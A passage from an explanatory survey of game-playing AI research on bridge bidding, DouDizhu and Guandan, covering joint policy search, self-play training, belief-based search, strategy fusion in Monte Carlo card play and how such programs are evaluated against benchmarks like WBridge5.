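Here P′(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under the new strategy, σ′(*a* | *h*) is the probability of then choosing action *a*, and *ha* is the position after that action. If the old and new strategies agree at *h*, the bracket is zero because *v*(*h*) is already the average of the forecasts that follow, so only changed decisions contribute. A player has to make the same change at every position in an information set, so the program adds up the contributions from those positions.

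In the example, two decisions change:

- opener bids two clubs with a strong hand, which contributes 1/4 × (−2 − 1) = −3/4;
- responder answers two clubs with four spades, which contributes 1/4 × (5 − (−2)) = 7/4.

The total is 1, which matches the rise from 1 to 2. The first term is the loss from using a bid that partner doesn't yet understand, and the second is the gain when partner learns to understand it. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for poker, would weight responder's change by how often opener bids two clubs under the old strategy. Opener never does, so the calculated gain would be zero. JPS uses the probability under the new strategy, so its calculation includes the 7/4.

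The search calculates *v* once for the whole game. It then follows chains of decisions, each of which can arise from the one before, and tries different actions at each decision. It keeps the best combination, or the old strategy if no combination improves on it. Tian and colleagues proved that, in a game without opponents, the method never makes a team worse. The team can still get stuck with a suboptimal strategy, because each chain changes only one information set per turn.

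They tested JPS on small cooperative games. In one game, a player sends several public bits to tell a partner a secret number. The poker method alone succeeded between 85% and 89% of the time on average, depending on the number of bits, and adding JPS raised this to 100%. In the largest version of a two-suit miniature of bridge, JPS raised the average score from 2.60 to 2.74, about half the distance to the best known score of 2.89.

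### Joint search in full bridge auctions

Bridge is too large for the complete calculation, so Tian and colleagues used random samples. They started from their self-play program, which had trained on 2.5 million random deals with IMPs from double-dummy analysis as the reward. In a small share of training games, the program paused during the auction to search over its own call and partner's next call, with the opponent between them bidding as usual. The network then learned from the best combinations. The proof no longer applies, both because bridge has opponents and because estimates from samples can be wrong.

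After two weeks of training, the program beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. After two days, its margin was 0.44 ± 0.21, and the margin for the program without joint search was 0.29 ± 0.22. These differences are too small relative to their standard errors to show how much joint search contributed.

A better test of the method uses ten opponents that Tian and colleagues trained separately by ordinary self-play. Against these opponents, their starting program gained 0.27 ± 0.13 IMPs per deal after further ordinary training, 0.37 ± 0.11 with a search that changed only one partner's call, and 0.66 ± 0.11 with JPS, which changed both partners' calls at once. The advantage of JPS over the one-partner search was much smaller when both searched equally often. The best JPS version searched in 5% of games and the one-partner version in only 1%. When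 JPS also searched in 1%, it gained 0.47 ± 0.11. At 10% it gained 0.39.

The example and the small games show that joint search can escape a bad equilibrium, but there is only weak evidence that this is why the bridge program improved. Having both partners try random calls at the same time is no substitute for joint search. When Tian and colleagues did this, the program got worse, much as Yeh and Lin's had.

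### Standard methods with a human starting point

Later work achieved larger margins without a special method for partners. Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, first trained a network to imitate WBridge5 bidding SAYC on a million deals. They then improved the network by self-play on 12.5 million deals, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was the raw double-dummy score divided by the largest possible score, 7,600 points.

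During self-play, the program faced randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This technique, *fictitious self-play*, is meant to stop a program from learning to beat its latest strategies while losing its ability to beat older ones. Later versions consistently beat earlier ones with this technique, whereas some lost to earlier ones with ordinary self-play.

The final program beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals. The table compares this with earlier results, including those of a 2020 program that Edward Lockhart and colleagues intended to cooperate with humans. The figures after ± are standard errors.

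| Program | Training | Test deals | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rong and colleagues | 1 million expert games, then self-play on 2 million deals | 64 | +0.25, no error given |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian (2019) | self-play only | 64 | +0.41 ± 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues | self-play on 2.5 million deals, with joint search | 1,000 | +0.63 ± 0.22 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | imitation of WBridge5, then search and further training | 10,000 | +0.85 ± 0.05 |
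| Kita and colleagues | imitation on 1 million deals, then self-play on 12.5 million | 1,000 | +1.24 ± 0.19 |

*Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines imitation and self-play with a search during the auction, and reports a margin of 0.98 IMPs.

Kita and colleagues' program couldn't beat WBridge5 without imitation, even with twice as many training steps and extensive tuning. They note that this conflicts with the 2019 claim that self-play alone is enough. It is also hard to reconcile with the success of the JPS program, which learned without human games. Those two successes came from the same three researchers, and no independent team has yet confirmed that a program can reach this level from scratch. Starting from a human system plausibly helps because partners who already share a language can improve it one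 bid at a time, instead of bidding at random and first having to agree on what anything means.

### Bidding rules written by a language model

In the programs described so far, self-play adjusts the numbers in a neural network. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues instead had the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash write and repeatedly edit code. Their system tested each new version in play and kept the promising ones, and the best became the opponents for the next round. One part of the code was a search method meant to work in any game, and the other contained rules of thumb for a particular game, such as which bids to prefer.

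Li and colleagues ran the whole process five times. For bridge, they paired identical agents as partners. Each agent could bid directly from its rules, or first guess the hidden cards and simulate how the game might continue. The table shows the average score across the five runs, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Simulations per decision | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
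| Against the same rules without search | 60.1% | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Against WBridge5 | 13.5% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 15.7% | 13.2% |

Search clearly improved on the rules alone, but every version lost heavily to WBridge5. The standard errors of about five to seven percentage points are too large to tell whether 1,600 simulations are really worse than 800.

The first row is a poor measure of skill because a large improvement from search may only mean that the original bidding was very bad. In the fourth run, the rules gave a positive value to bidding a suit and set no upper limit, so the agents kept raising the contract until they reached grand slams, which require all thirteen tricks, and failed. Search corrected some of these failures and beat the unsearched rules in 77.5% to 85.0% of cases, among the best results of any run. Yet the searching version still lost more than 5,000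 points per deal on average to WBridge5. In the third run, search made much less difference, with scores of 50.0% to 65.5%, but the agents lost only 439 to 668 points per deal.

With search, the agents that used neural networks trained by PPO won fewer deals against WBridge5 than the rule-based agents did, but had fewer disastrous results. They scored only about 5% and lost roughly 1,250 to 1,400 points per deal, compared with 1,930 to 2,085 for the rule-based agents. The networks were small and served as a general test across many games, so these results don't show how well PPO could do with training designed for bridge.

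### What beating WBridge5 shows

WBridge5 is a useful benchmark because its author built it independently of the learning programs, and it has played against many other programs and people. Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal. By that standard, Kita and colleagues' margin of 1.24 is large. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis (2025)*, a paper on double-dummy play, says that there has been "virtually no progress" in bridge bidding since 1996. This seems too harsh, since newer programs have consistently beaten WBridge5, although there are fair objections to how researchers measure those wins.

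One problem is that luck has a large effect on short tests. The standard errors from the 1,000-deal tests imply that the result of a single deal typically varies by six or seven IMPs, so a test of 64 deals has a standard error of roughly 0.75 to 0.87 IMPs per deal. Rong and colleagues' lead of 0.25 therefore doesn't show whether their program is better or worse than WBridge5. The standard error of 0.27 for the 2019 self-play program also looks about three times too small.

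Tian and colleagues convert their program's average lead of 0.63 IMPs per deal into a 99.8% chance of winning "a standard match". That figure is right for a match of 1,000 deals. According to the World Bridge Federation's *22nd World Computer-Bridge Championship* (2018), knockout matches at that event lasted 64 deals. With the same lead, a program would win a match of that length only about 77% of the time.

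The scoring also favours the learned programs, because both their training and the tests used double-dummy results, which assume that every player can see all the cards. WBridge5 bids for real card play, so it may sensibly stay out of a contract that depends on guessing who has a missing queen, and then lose points because the double-dummy result involves no guess. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness, as do Kita and colleagues. Neither test shows how the programs' contracts would fare in real play.

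WBridge5 may also misinterpret its opponents' bids, because it follows human conventions and a learned program can invent its own. If WBridge5 treats a one-heart opening as showing at least twelve points when it may show only four, the learned program gains from an undisclosed agreement. In a tournament between people, the pair would have to disclose that agreement. Nobody knows how much of the learned programs' margins would remain with proper disclosure.

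Even a fair win over WBridge5 wouldn't measure exploitability, because WBridge5 doesn't study the learned system or adapt to it. In tests, the JPS program always chose the call its network rated highest, so an opponent with a copy of the network could work out which hands would lead to each call. Researchers could partly measure exploitability by freezing a bidding program and training a new one to beat it. If the new program won by two IMPs per deal, the frozen one would be beatable by at least that much, but if it failed to win, a better opponent might still succeed.

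Li and colleagues measured exploitability in small two-player games, where a computer can find the best counter-strategy. One of their methods guessed the opponent's hidden cards from earlier actions. Adding it to the best version of their search increased exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21, because an opponent who knew the method could mislead it. Bridge programs also have to infer hidden cards from their opponents' bids, so they may have a similar weakness that matches against WBridge5 wouldn't reveal.

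These matches don't test how well a program plays with an unfamiliar partner either. Every learned program was partnered with a copy of itself, as was WBridge5, so a program could win all these matches with a bidding language that no other partner understands. The world computer championship also pairs identical programs, and each of the nine entries in 2018 was a team of four identical bots. Tian and colleagues played programs from separate training runs against each other, but not as partners.

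### Explaining a learned system to opponents

Bridge law requires a pair to disclose its agreements, including those it has learned from experience. When two copies of a network play as partners, their agreement is the network itself. The network Tian and colleagues used is small but still contains roughly 220,000 numbers. Giving it to an opposing program would fully disclose the agreement, because the program could use it to check which hands fit the bidding, but a human opponent would need a description.

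One way to describe the program's calls is to deal many random hands to the bidder, keep those with which the program would have made the same calls, and summarise them. This is practical because a call depends only on the bidder's hand and the public auction, so the other hands need not be dealt. Tian and colleagues made their table of opening bids by examining the points and suit lengths that went with each bid.

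Such summaries leave out a lot. Most four-point hands have to pass or make another bid, and "four to sixteen points and four to six hearts" doesn't specify which ones qualify. The network may also use details that points ignore. Yeh and Lin gave their program the raw cards because tens and nines can matter. Later bids are even harder to describe, because their meaning depends on the whole auction, including bids the player could have made but didn't.

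A network that estimates partner's cards could help explain bids to opponents. Yeh and Lin trained one to predict partner's suit lengths and points, and showed five randomly chosen examples in which partner had made two bids. In one, partner had five spades and five points, and the network estimated 5.1 and 5.0. In another, partner had five diamonds, and the network estimated 3.0. A bid might show two quite different types of hand, which an average can hide, so opponents would also need the range of possibilities. The network would also have to work without the cards of the player using it, or its explanation would reveal something about that player's hand.

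Programs can instead start with a bidding system that people already know. In an initial experiment, Yeh and Lin fixed the first bid to follow SAYC and let the program learn the rest. Kita and colleagues also began with SAYC but let self-play change the meaning of any bid. Bridge Base Online's *Introducing GIBBO* describes a more cautious design for the site's robot, in which a neural network estimates how many tricks a contract will make but the bidding rules and conventions stay the same. The robot's existing explanations therefore still apply, but it can't discover a better system.

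Because Li and colleagues' bidding rules were ordinary program code, the researchers could trace the failing grand slams to a particular rule. A bridge player may not find code easy to understand, but it is easier to inspect than a table of weights. Rong and colleagues planned to translate what their network had learned into a convention that people could play.

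## Programs that learn DouDizhu and Guandan by playing themselves

Guandan has no auction, and DouDizhu's only decides who will be the landlord. During play, partners in both games can communicate only by playing cards or passing. They cooperate more by helping each other get rid of cards and stopping the opponents from doing so than by describing their hands. A player can pass to let a partner keep the lead, lead a low card to a partner who is about to go out, or play a bomb to stop an opponent who is about to win.

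Zha and colleagues published several examples of these moves by their program DouZero. In one, a peasant has the lead and the other peasant has a single card left. DouZero rated leading a three at 0.971, where 1 is a certain win, and leading a four at 0.808. One four was still out, and if the partner held it, it would beat a three but not another four.

### One hand, card by card

Another of their examples comes from Botzone, a website where programs play each other. DouZero played both peasants. D is the peasant who plays after the landlord, and U is the one who plays before. Cards rank from three up to ace, then two, then the jokers. A player may add any single card to three of a kind. The players started with these hands:

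- Landlord: 3 3 3 5 5 5 6 7 9 9 J J J J Q K 2 2 and both jokers
- D: 4 4 4 4 5 6 7 7 8 9 9 10 Q K K A A
- U: 3 6 6 7 8 8 8 10 10 10 Q Q K A A 2 2

| Round | Plays, in order | Cards left: landlord, D, U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Landlord 333+6, D passes, U 888+3, landlord JJJJ, both pass | 12, 17, 13 |
| 2 | Landlord 555+7, D passes, U 10-10-10+7, landlord both jokers, both pass | 6, 17, 9 |
| 3 | Landlord 99, D AA, U 22, both pass | 4, 15, 7 |
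| 4 | U AA, landlord 22, D 4444, both pass | 2, 11, 5 |
| 5 | D Q, U K, both pass | 2, 10, 4 |
| 6 | U 66, both pass | 2, 10, 2 |
| 7 | U QQ and wins | 2, 10, 0 |

The landlord has by far the best hand, with a bomb and both jokers. In round 3, U plays twos on D's aces, even though D is its partner. This stops the landlord from taking the lead with its own pair of twos, which are then useless until U leads the aces.

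D's bomb in round 4 is essential. All the aces, twos and jokers have been played, so if the landlord keeps the lead and plays the king, only a bomb can beat it. Otherwise the landlord will play the queen next. D has to play the bomb of fours either now or on the king.

In round 6, D could beat the sixes but passes. The only cards hidden from D are three queens and a king, and each of the other players holds two of them. A landlord with two queens would have played them on the sixes and won. So U must have a pair of queens, and D can safely leave the lead with U.

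Zha and colleagues present this pass as evidence that DouZero has learned not to fight its partner. The evidence is weak, because the peasants would also have won if D had played sevens or nines, which U's queens beat. U also took an unnecessary risk by leading the sixes before the queens, since the opposite order would have won even if the landlord had held a pair of sevens. The twos in round 3 and the bomb in round 4 are better examples of cooperation, and neither involves passing on a partner's play.

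### Learning from the final result

DouZero has three networks, one for the landlord and one for each peasant. It learns by repeating three steps:

1. The program deals random cards and plays all three seats. At each turn, the network for that seat scores every legal move. The program plays the move with the highest score, or a random one 1% of the time.
2. At the end of the game, it labels every move with that side's final result, either +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or the points scored. Both peasants' moves get the same label, whichever peasant went out.
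3. Each network adjusts its scores to bring them closer to the labels, by reducing the average of (Q(*s*, *a*) − *G*)². Here *s* is what the player could see, *a* is the move, Q is the network's score and *G* is the final result.

This is a *Monte Carlo* method, meaning it learns from the results of complete games instead of from its own estimates of later positions.

DouDizhu has 27,472 possible moves. Many networks have a separate output for each move, so they learn little about moves they have rarely tried. DouZero instead receives the move as an input, in a grid that shows how many cards of each rank are played. If it learns that three kings with a three is a good play, it can apply this to three jacks with a three.

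The input to a peasant's network also includes the peasant's hand, the unseen cards as one pool, the number of cards each player has left, and the last fifteen moves. It doesn't include a separate estimate of the partner's hand.

After 30 days of training on one server, DouZero won 58.6% of games against DeltaDou, the strongest earlier program, which estimated hidden cards and searched ahead. It won 65.9% against a network trained on 226,230 games between strong human players. DouZero's moves became more like those of human experts for the first five days of training, then less like them as its results kept improving.

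### Dividing the credit between partners

The shared label rewards both peasants for cooperating, since a move that helps a partner win gets the same label as going out. But it doesn't separate one peasant's contribution from the other's. If D makes a good pass, U then wastes the lead, and the peasants lose, both moves are labeled as losing.

Over enough games, these errors average out. Suppose passing in a certain type of position raises the peasants' chance of winning from 50% to 52%. A program needs about 5,000 games with each choice before the difference is twice its standard error. A network can pool results from similar positions, but DouZero still needed billions of moves to train.

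Even with more games, the peasants can get stuck with a system that they could improve only if both changed at once. Tian and colleagues' joint search addresses this problem in bridge bidding.

Later programs mostly tried to make the labels more informative. *DouZero+* (Youpeng Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added a "coach" network that takes all three starting hands as input and predicts the landlord's chance of winning. The program skips overly one-sided deals because their results depend little on how anyone plays. In one such deal, the landlord had four aces, two twos and the red joker, and the coach gave the landlord a 99% chance of winning. Skipping one-sided deals improved the peasants' play more than the landlord's.

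DouZero+ also predicts the hand of the player who moves next. The researchers call this opponent modelling, although for D the next player is U, a partner. They first tested the idea by showing each network the next player's actual cards. Both the actual cards and the learned predictions helped the peasants most. The researchers suggest that the peasants could both block the landlord and cooperate better. They changed all the seats together, so the results don't separate these two benefits. Showing only U the landlord's cards, or only D the partner's, could have separated them.

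PerfectDou, which Guan Yang and colleagues published in 2022, uses hidden cards during training in a different way. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, explain the general approach. A second network, the *critic*, sees everything and estimates how the game will go. The playing network sees only what a player may see, and learns from each move's *advantage*:

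A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

In this formula, *s* is the full position including the hidden cards, Q is the expected result after the move, and V is the average of Q over the moves the player might have made. If the deal was hopeless for the peasants, V is already low and they get little blame for losing. The playing network must still act the same way on all deals that look the same from its seat, so it can't learn a strategy that depends on seeing its partner's cards.

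Some luck remains even with a critic. Suppose D passes and U then chooses at random between a winning lead and a losing one. The pass is worth 0 on average, but a standard method would credit it with close to +1 or −1, depending on U's choice. Fan and Farina's method uses the critic to average over the moves U might make, which removes this source of noise if the critic is exact. Their program beat PerfectDou with a matched training budget.

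DouZero and DouZero+ learned only to play the cards. *AlphaDou* (Lei and Lei, 2024) also learned to bid, with a network that estimates both the chance of winning and the expected score. The move most likely to win may not have the highest expected score, because each bomb doubles the stake. Zha and colleagues found that DouZero used bombs freely, even in losing positions, when trained to win as often as possible, but was much more cautious when trained to score points.

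Bidding also changes who has the advantage. With random roles, DouZero's landlord won only 41.6% of games against its own peasants. In another test by Zha and colleagues, a separate network chose the landlord by bidding, and the three different programs in the seats won 58.0%, 46.1% and 38.1% of their games. These rates add up to 142.2%. Since a game has one winner when the landlord wins and two when the peasants win, landlords must have won about 58% of all games. A program trained on random roles therefore practises with many weak landlord hands that a sensible player would never bid on.

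### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest published results for DouDizhu. Its program, Ataraxos, uses the same general design for DouDizhu, Hanabi and the board game Stratego. The design combines a network that learns by self-play, a network that predicts hidden cards, and a search before each move.

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies when players have hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat rock will play paper, then learn to play scissors against itself, and eventually return to rock. Ataraxos reduces these swings by penalizing predictable play and limiting how far each update can change the strategy. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink later in training. In DouDizhu, the penalty stays constant for 500 training rounds, then falls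 in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The learning rate, which controls the size of updates, stays constant for 5,000 rounds, then falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. After 50,000 rounds, each would be a tenth of its starting value.

The convergence proofs that Fan and Farina cite for this kind of training cover two-player zero-sum games, so they don't guarantee that two peasants will find their best joint strategy. The peasants also make their random choices separately, so even perfect training could bring them only to a TME, not a TMECor.

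Ataraxos trains its second network, the *belief network*, on games from the finished self-play program. This network goes through the unseen cards from highest to lowest and predicts who has each one, using the play so far and the cards it has already assigned. When the player is a peasant, either the landlord or the partner has each unseen card, so one prediction per card covers both hands.

Before each play, Ataraxos searches as follows:

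1. It builds up its play in small steps, such as choosing the type of combination and then the cards. At each step it lists the available options.
2. It draws about 200 possible layouts of the hidden cards from the belief network and divides them among the options. With ten options, each gets twenty.
3. It plays out every layout to the end of the game, using the self-play network for all three players, and averages the results for each option.
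4. It shifts probability towards the options with better averages, in a single damped update like those in training, and then makes its choice.

The last step limits the effect of a poor estimate. Ignoring any extra pull towards random play, the update multiplies each option's probability by *e* to the power of five times its average result, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If there are two options at 50% each and one scores 0.2 more on average, its probability rises to 73%.

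In the simulations, the partner plays like the self-play network. This is nearly right when the real partner is another copy of Ataraxos, but it could be badly wrong with an unfamiliar player.

Sokota and colleagues tested the program on 10,000 deals against each opponent, playing every deal twice with the roles exchanged. The results are in points per game. The stake starts at one point and doubles with each bomb. The figures after ± are standard errors.

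| Program | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ataraxos | +0.199 ± 0.015 | +0.350 ± 0.016 |
| Ataraxos without search | +0.152 ± 0.004 | +0.286 ± 0.004 |
| PerfectDou | – | +0.142 ± 0.004 |

Most of the improvement comes from self-play training, which took two days on four H100 processors. Training the belief network took another eight hours. Ataraxos with search beat its network without search by 0.107 ± 0.012.

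These margins are many times larger than their standard errors, so Ataraxos is clearly better than both older programs. The DouDizhu tests included no human players, no bidding and no match against AlphaDou, which Lei and Lei had described as the best publicly available model. They also didn't measure Ataraxos's exploitability.

### Guandan: labelling cooperative moves

DanZero applied DouZero's Monte Carlo method to Guandan. DanZero+ then refined the trained network with PPO, the algorithm that Kita and colleagues used for bridge bidding. Starting from a trained network was probably important, because when Zha and colleagues tried a related method from scratch on DouDizhu, it could not handle the huge number of possible moves.

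Yanggong, Pan and Wang (2024), in *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating*, argued that agents of this kind didn't cooperate enough. Their program, GuanZero, adds labels for three types of behaviour to the information its network receives:

- *cooperating*: passing when the player could beat a partner's recent play;
- *dwarfing*: leading a combination with more cards than one of the opponents has left, so that this opponent can't follow;
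- *assisting*: leading a combination with fewer cards than the partner has left, so that the partner may be able to follow.

For each type, the label shows whether the move being considered is an example of it, a refusal, or neither because the situation doesn't arise. The labels contain no new information, since a program could work them out from the cards and moves it already sees, but the network no longer has to learn to recognize the category itself. The labels carry no reward, so the network still learns from results alone whether passing is a good idea.

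In one example, a player passes when their partner plays a two, a high card in that round, despite holding both kinds of joker. The partner has eight cards left and the player has eleven, so the partner is closer to going out, and the pair finish first and second. In another, a player leads a low single card to a partner with four cards left, instead of a larger combination that would empty the player's own hand faster. The partner wins the trick with a joker, and the pair again finish first and second.

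Yanggong and colleagues played 1,000 rounds from each side of the table against three opponents. GuanZero's win rates were:

| Opponent | As the team that starts | As the other team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | 99% | 97% |
| Rule-based winner of a Chinese Guandan competition | 82% | 81% |
| Their own agent based on DouZero | 75% | 77% |

The GuanZero paper credits the labels for the win over the DouZero-based agent. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report results for a version of GuanZero with only the labels removed, so other differences between the agents may have contributed. Even that test wouldn't have separated the effect of cooperation from that of blocking, because the dwarfing label is aimed at opponents.

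GuanZero also cooperated more often than random players, who passed on about a third of their opportunities. This shows that training changed its behaviour, but doesn't show that it cooperated well. U's twos in the DouDizhu hand were a good play, but this measure would have counted them as a refusal to cooperate. The researchers note that more cooperation doesn't necessarily mean more wins.

### A better prediction that didn't improve training

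A Guandan match contains many rounds, which makes it even harder to give credit for a move. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, collected 2,000 matches with an average of 12.3 rounds each and about 97 decisions per round. Following DanZero, their standard method gives all of a team's moves in a round the same label:

*G* = *r* + *y*

Here *r* is the number of levels the team gained or lost in the round, and *y* is +1 if the team won the match and −1 if it lost. If a team gains two levels but later loses the match, every move either partner made in that round gets the label +1.

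The label ignores the state of the match, although a gain of two levels may be worth more when a team is close to winning. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict the winner from public information such as the two teams' levels. They then added the change in a team's predicted chance of winning, ΔΦ, to the label:

*G* = *r* + *y* + βΔΦ

In the version they chose to study further, β was about 2, so a round that raised the team's chance from 50% to 70% added about 0.4 to the label.

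The extra term, which let the value of a gain depend on the state of the match, made predictions slightly but reliably better on matches the model hadn't seen. The training results also seemed promising, as one program trained with the new label beat its counterpart in about 57% of 2,000 matches.

But that program came from one of five training runs, and the results varied between runs. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is an even contest and 1 means winning every match, the new label changed the result by an average of +0.034 (95% interval −0.080 to 0.147). They then registered a plan for five more runs, and the new label did worse in all five, with an average change of −0.056 (−0.083 to −0.030). Across all ten runs, the average was −0.030 (−0.084 to 0.025), so there is no evidence that the label helps.

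One possible reason is that ΔΦ depends only on the result of the round, so a good pass gets the same label as a partner's mistake a moment later. Zou and colleagues checked several other explanations, including weak predictions and a poor choice of which program to test, and none accounted for the pattern. They trained for only 2,000 matches per run, which is fairly short, and used a simpler method than DanZero+, so the label might still help in other setups.

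The study also weakens the evidence from other Guandan and DouDizhu programs. Playing more test games measures one trained program more precisely, but doesn't show whether the method would work again if training were repeated. GuanZero's win rate of about 76% is probably too high to be the result of a lucky training run. Smaller improvements, such as those in DouZero+, need to be confirmed by repeated training.

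### Cooperation or card skill?

In most of these tests, one program controls both partners, so a win could come from good teamwork or from each partner judging its own cards well. Zha and colleagues noticed that DouZero tended to do better as the peasants than as the landlord, and suggested cooperation as a possible reason. Against DeltaDou, for example, it won 68.4% of games as the peasants and 48.7% as the landlord.

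The peasants win more often in every pairing of DouZero and DeltaDou, including when each program plays against itself, so a fairer comparison measures how much each side improves when DouZero replaces DeltaDou. The peasants' win rate rises from 58.8% to 68.4% against DeltaDou's landlord and from 51.3% to 58.4% against DouZero's, an average gain of 8.4 percentage points. The landlord's average gain is 8.7 points. DouZero improved both roles about equally, so these results are not evidence that it is especially good at cooperation.

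Sokota and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Ataraxos, that search is especially useful for coordinating the peasants. Their results by role show the peasants' average score for each pairing:

| Peasants | Landlord: Ataraxos | Landlord: Ataraxos without search | Landlord: PerfectDou | Landlord: DouZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ataraxos | 0.696 | 0.827 | 0.855 | 1.003 |
| Ataraxos without search | 0.612 | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
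| PerfectDou | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.601 | 0.656 |
| DouZero | 0.301 | 0.304 | 0.373 | 0.453 |

Adding search gains the peasants 0.120 and the landlord 0.095 against a version of the program that doesn't search, and 0.084 and 0.131 against one that does. The standard errors are roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so there is no sign that search helps the peasants more than the landlord.

PerfectDou's improvement over DouZero is the best hint of better teamwork. Against PerfectDou, DouZero or Ataraxos without search, replacing DouZero with PerfectDou gains the peasants 0.203 to 0.228 but the landlord only 0.055 to 0.080. Against the full Ataraxos, the gains are almost equal, at 0.155 for the peasants and 0.148 for the landlord, though with larger standard errors of about 0.05. Part of the peasants' larger gain against the first three opponents must come from replacing two players instead of one. The rest could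 come from cooperation, or the peasants' seats may offer more scope for individual skill.

A clearer test would have two programs, A and B, play the same deals against a fixed landlord as four pairs of peasants: A with A, B with B, and A with B in both orders. If each peasant's skill just adds to the other's, the two matching pairs will have the same total score as the two mixed pairs. Any extra score for the matching pairs shows how much the programs depend on a partner with the same habits. The test would still miss forms of cooperation that work with any partner, such as leading a low card to a partner with one card left.

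Zha and colleagues came close to running this test. In their games with bidding, DouZero, DeltaDou and the network trained on human games took the three seats in all six orders, so the peasants were always two different programs. DouZero had the highest win rate, so its skill doesn't depend entirely on having a copy of itself as partner. But the researchers reported only each program's total, not the results for each pair of peasants, and their games with matching pairs had no bidding. Later cross-play experiments studied mixed partnerships more directly.

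## Search during card play, and matches against human champions

Before each play in DouDizhu, Ataraxos simulates the rest of the game with players who see only their own cards. Bridge and Skat programs have mostly used an older and simpler search, in which the simulated players can see everyone's cards. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo* (PIMC) search has three steps:

1. Deal the hidden cards at random many times, in ways that fit what the player has seen.
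2. For each sampled deal and each card the player could play, work out the result if everyone could see all the hands and played perfectly from then on.
3. Average each card's results over the sampled deals, and play the card with the highest average.

Solinas, Rebstock and Buro (2019), in *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games*, call GIB the first program to use this search successfully in a trick-taking game. Ginsberg, in *GIB* (2001), described the program as the strongest bridge program of its time and roughly as good as a human expert. The method suits these games because computers can quickly solve deals in which all the cards are visible, and each trick reveals more of the hidden cards.

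### Strategy fusion

Suppose declarer is playing in no trump and holds ♠K103 opposite dummy's ♠AJ2. The contract depends on winning three spade tricks, and either defender is equally likely to have the queen. Suppose declarer leads the three and West plays a low card. If West has the queen, dummy's jack wins. If East has it, declarer should play dummy's ace and then lead the two towards the ten.

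Declarer also has a plan in hearts that works if West has the king, which is 75% likely given the bidding. Starting either plan rules out the other.

A PIMC program might sample 200 deals, with each defender holding the queen in 100 of them. The open-card solver works with all hands visible, so it plays the jack in one half and the ace in the other, and leading a spade wins all 200 times. The heart plan wins about 150 times. The program therefore leads a spade, but when it has to play from dummy, it can't tell which defender has the queen and must choose one card for both cases. Its chance of winning is then 50%, compared with 75% for the heart plan.

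This mistake is called *strategy fusion*, because the program combines two strategies that it can't follow at the same time. It averages the best result on each deal:

½ × max(1, 0) + ½ × max(0, 1) = 1

when it needs the best average result from a single choice:

max(½ × 1 + ½ × 0, ½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = ½.

Sampling more deals only makes the wrong number more precise.

In *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, Cazenave and Ventos (2019) proposed a search that avoids the mistake given enough time. For each way of playing, it records the sampled deals in which that play wins. In the example, the jack wins in half of the deals and the ace wins in the other half, and the search can't merge these results into a single play that wins every deal. It still assumes that the opponents can see every card.

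### Why defenders have a bigger problem

A declarer who uses PIMC overestimates only what they themselves will know. A defender who uses it also overestimates what their partner will know, which makes signals look worthless.

Suppose East has the ace of diamonds and must follow to a heart trick with the eight or the two, neither of which can win. The defenders will beat the contract only if West, who is winning the trick, leads a diamond next. West can't see East's hand and, without a signal, has to guess between diamonds and clubs. If the pair has agreed that the eight signals for a diamond, playing it raises their chance of beating the contract from 50% to 100%. But in every deal that East's program samples, West can see the ace of diamonds and leads a diamond whichever heart East plays. The search therefore gives the eight and the two the same score and doesn't favor the eight.

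Programmers can add signalling rules by hand, or let the simulated players search from their own point of view. The second approach, recursive Monte Carlo search, improves on PIMC in both Skat and bridge but takes much longer, according to *Optimizing αμ* (2021). For the search to find any benefit in playing the eight, the simulated partner would also have to draw conclusions from it.

### Every seven-trick ending, with open cards

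A perfect open-card solver wouldn't fix this either. Isaac Stone, Nathan Sturtevant and Jonathan Schaeffer came close to one in 2025, when they solved every bridge ending in which each player has seven cards left. There are about 10³⁰ such endings, counting the five choices of trumps or no trump. Treating equivalent cards as the same reduces that to about 200 quadrillion.

The researchers worked backwards, solving endings with one card per player, then two, and using the stored results at each step. To save space, they grouped endings that must have the same result. If each player has two cards, all eight cards are in the same suit, and North has the two highest, North and South win both tricks however the other six cards lie, so one entry can cover all 90 arrangements. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* reports that the finished database has about 700 billion entries and takes up roughly 1.5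 terabytes. Building it took an estimated 140 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The researchers checked about 500 million positions against an ordinary solver and plan to extend the method to full deals.

The database contains only double-dummy results. A defender with seven cards left can also see dummy's seven, which leaves 3,432 ways to divide the other fourteen between partner and declarer. With the database, a program could average over all of them instead of taking a sample. That would remove the sampling error, but the program would still lead a spade in the earlier example and still rate East's eight and two as equal. The database should be more useful for judging contracts, which is what the researchers built it for.

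### The NukkAI match

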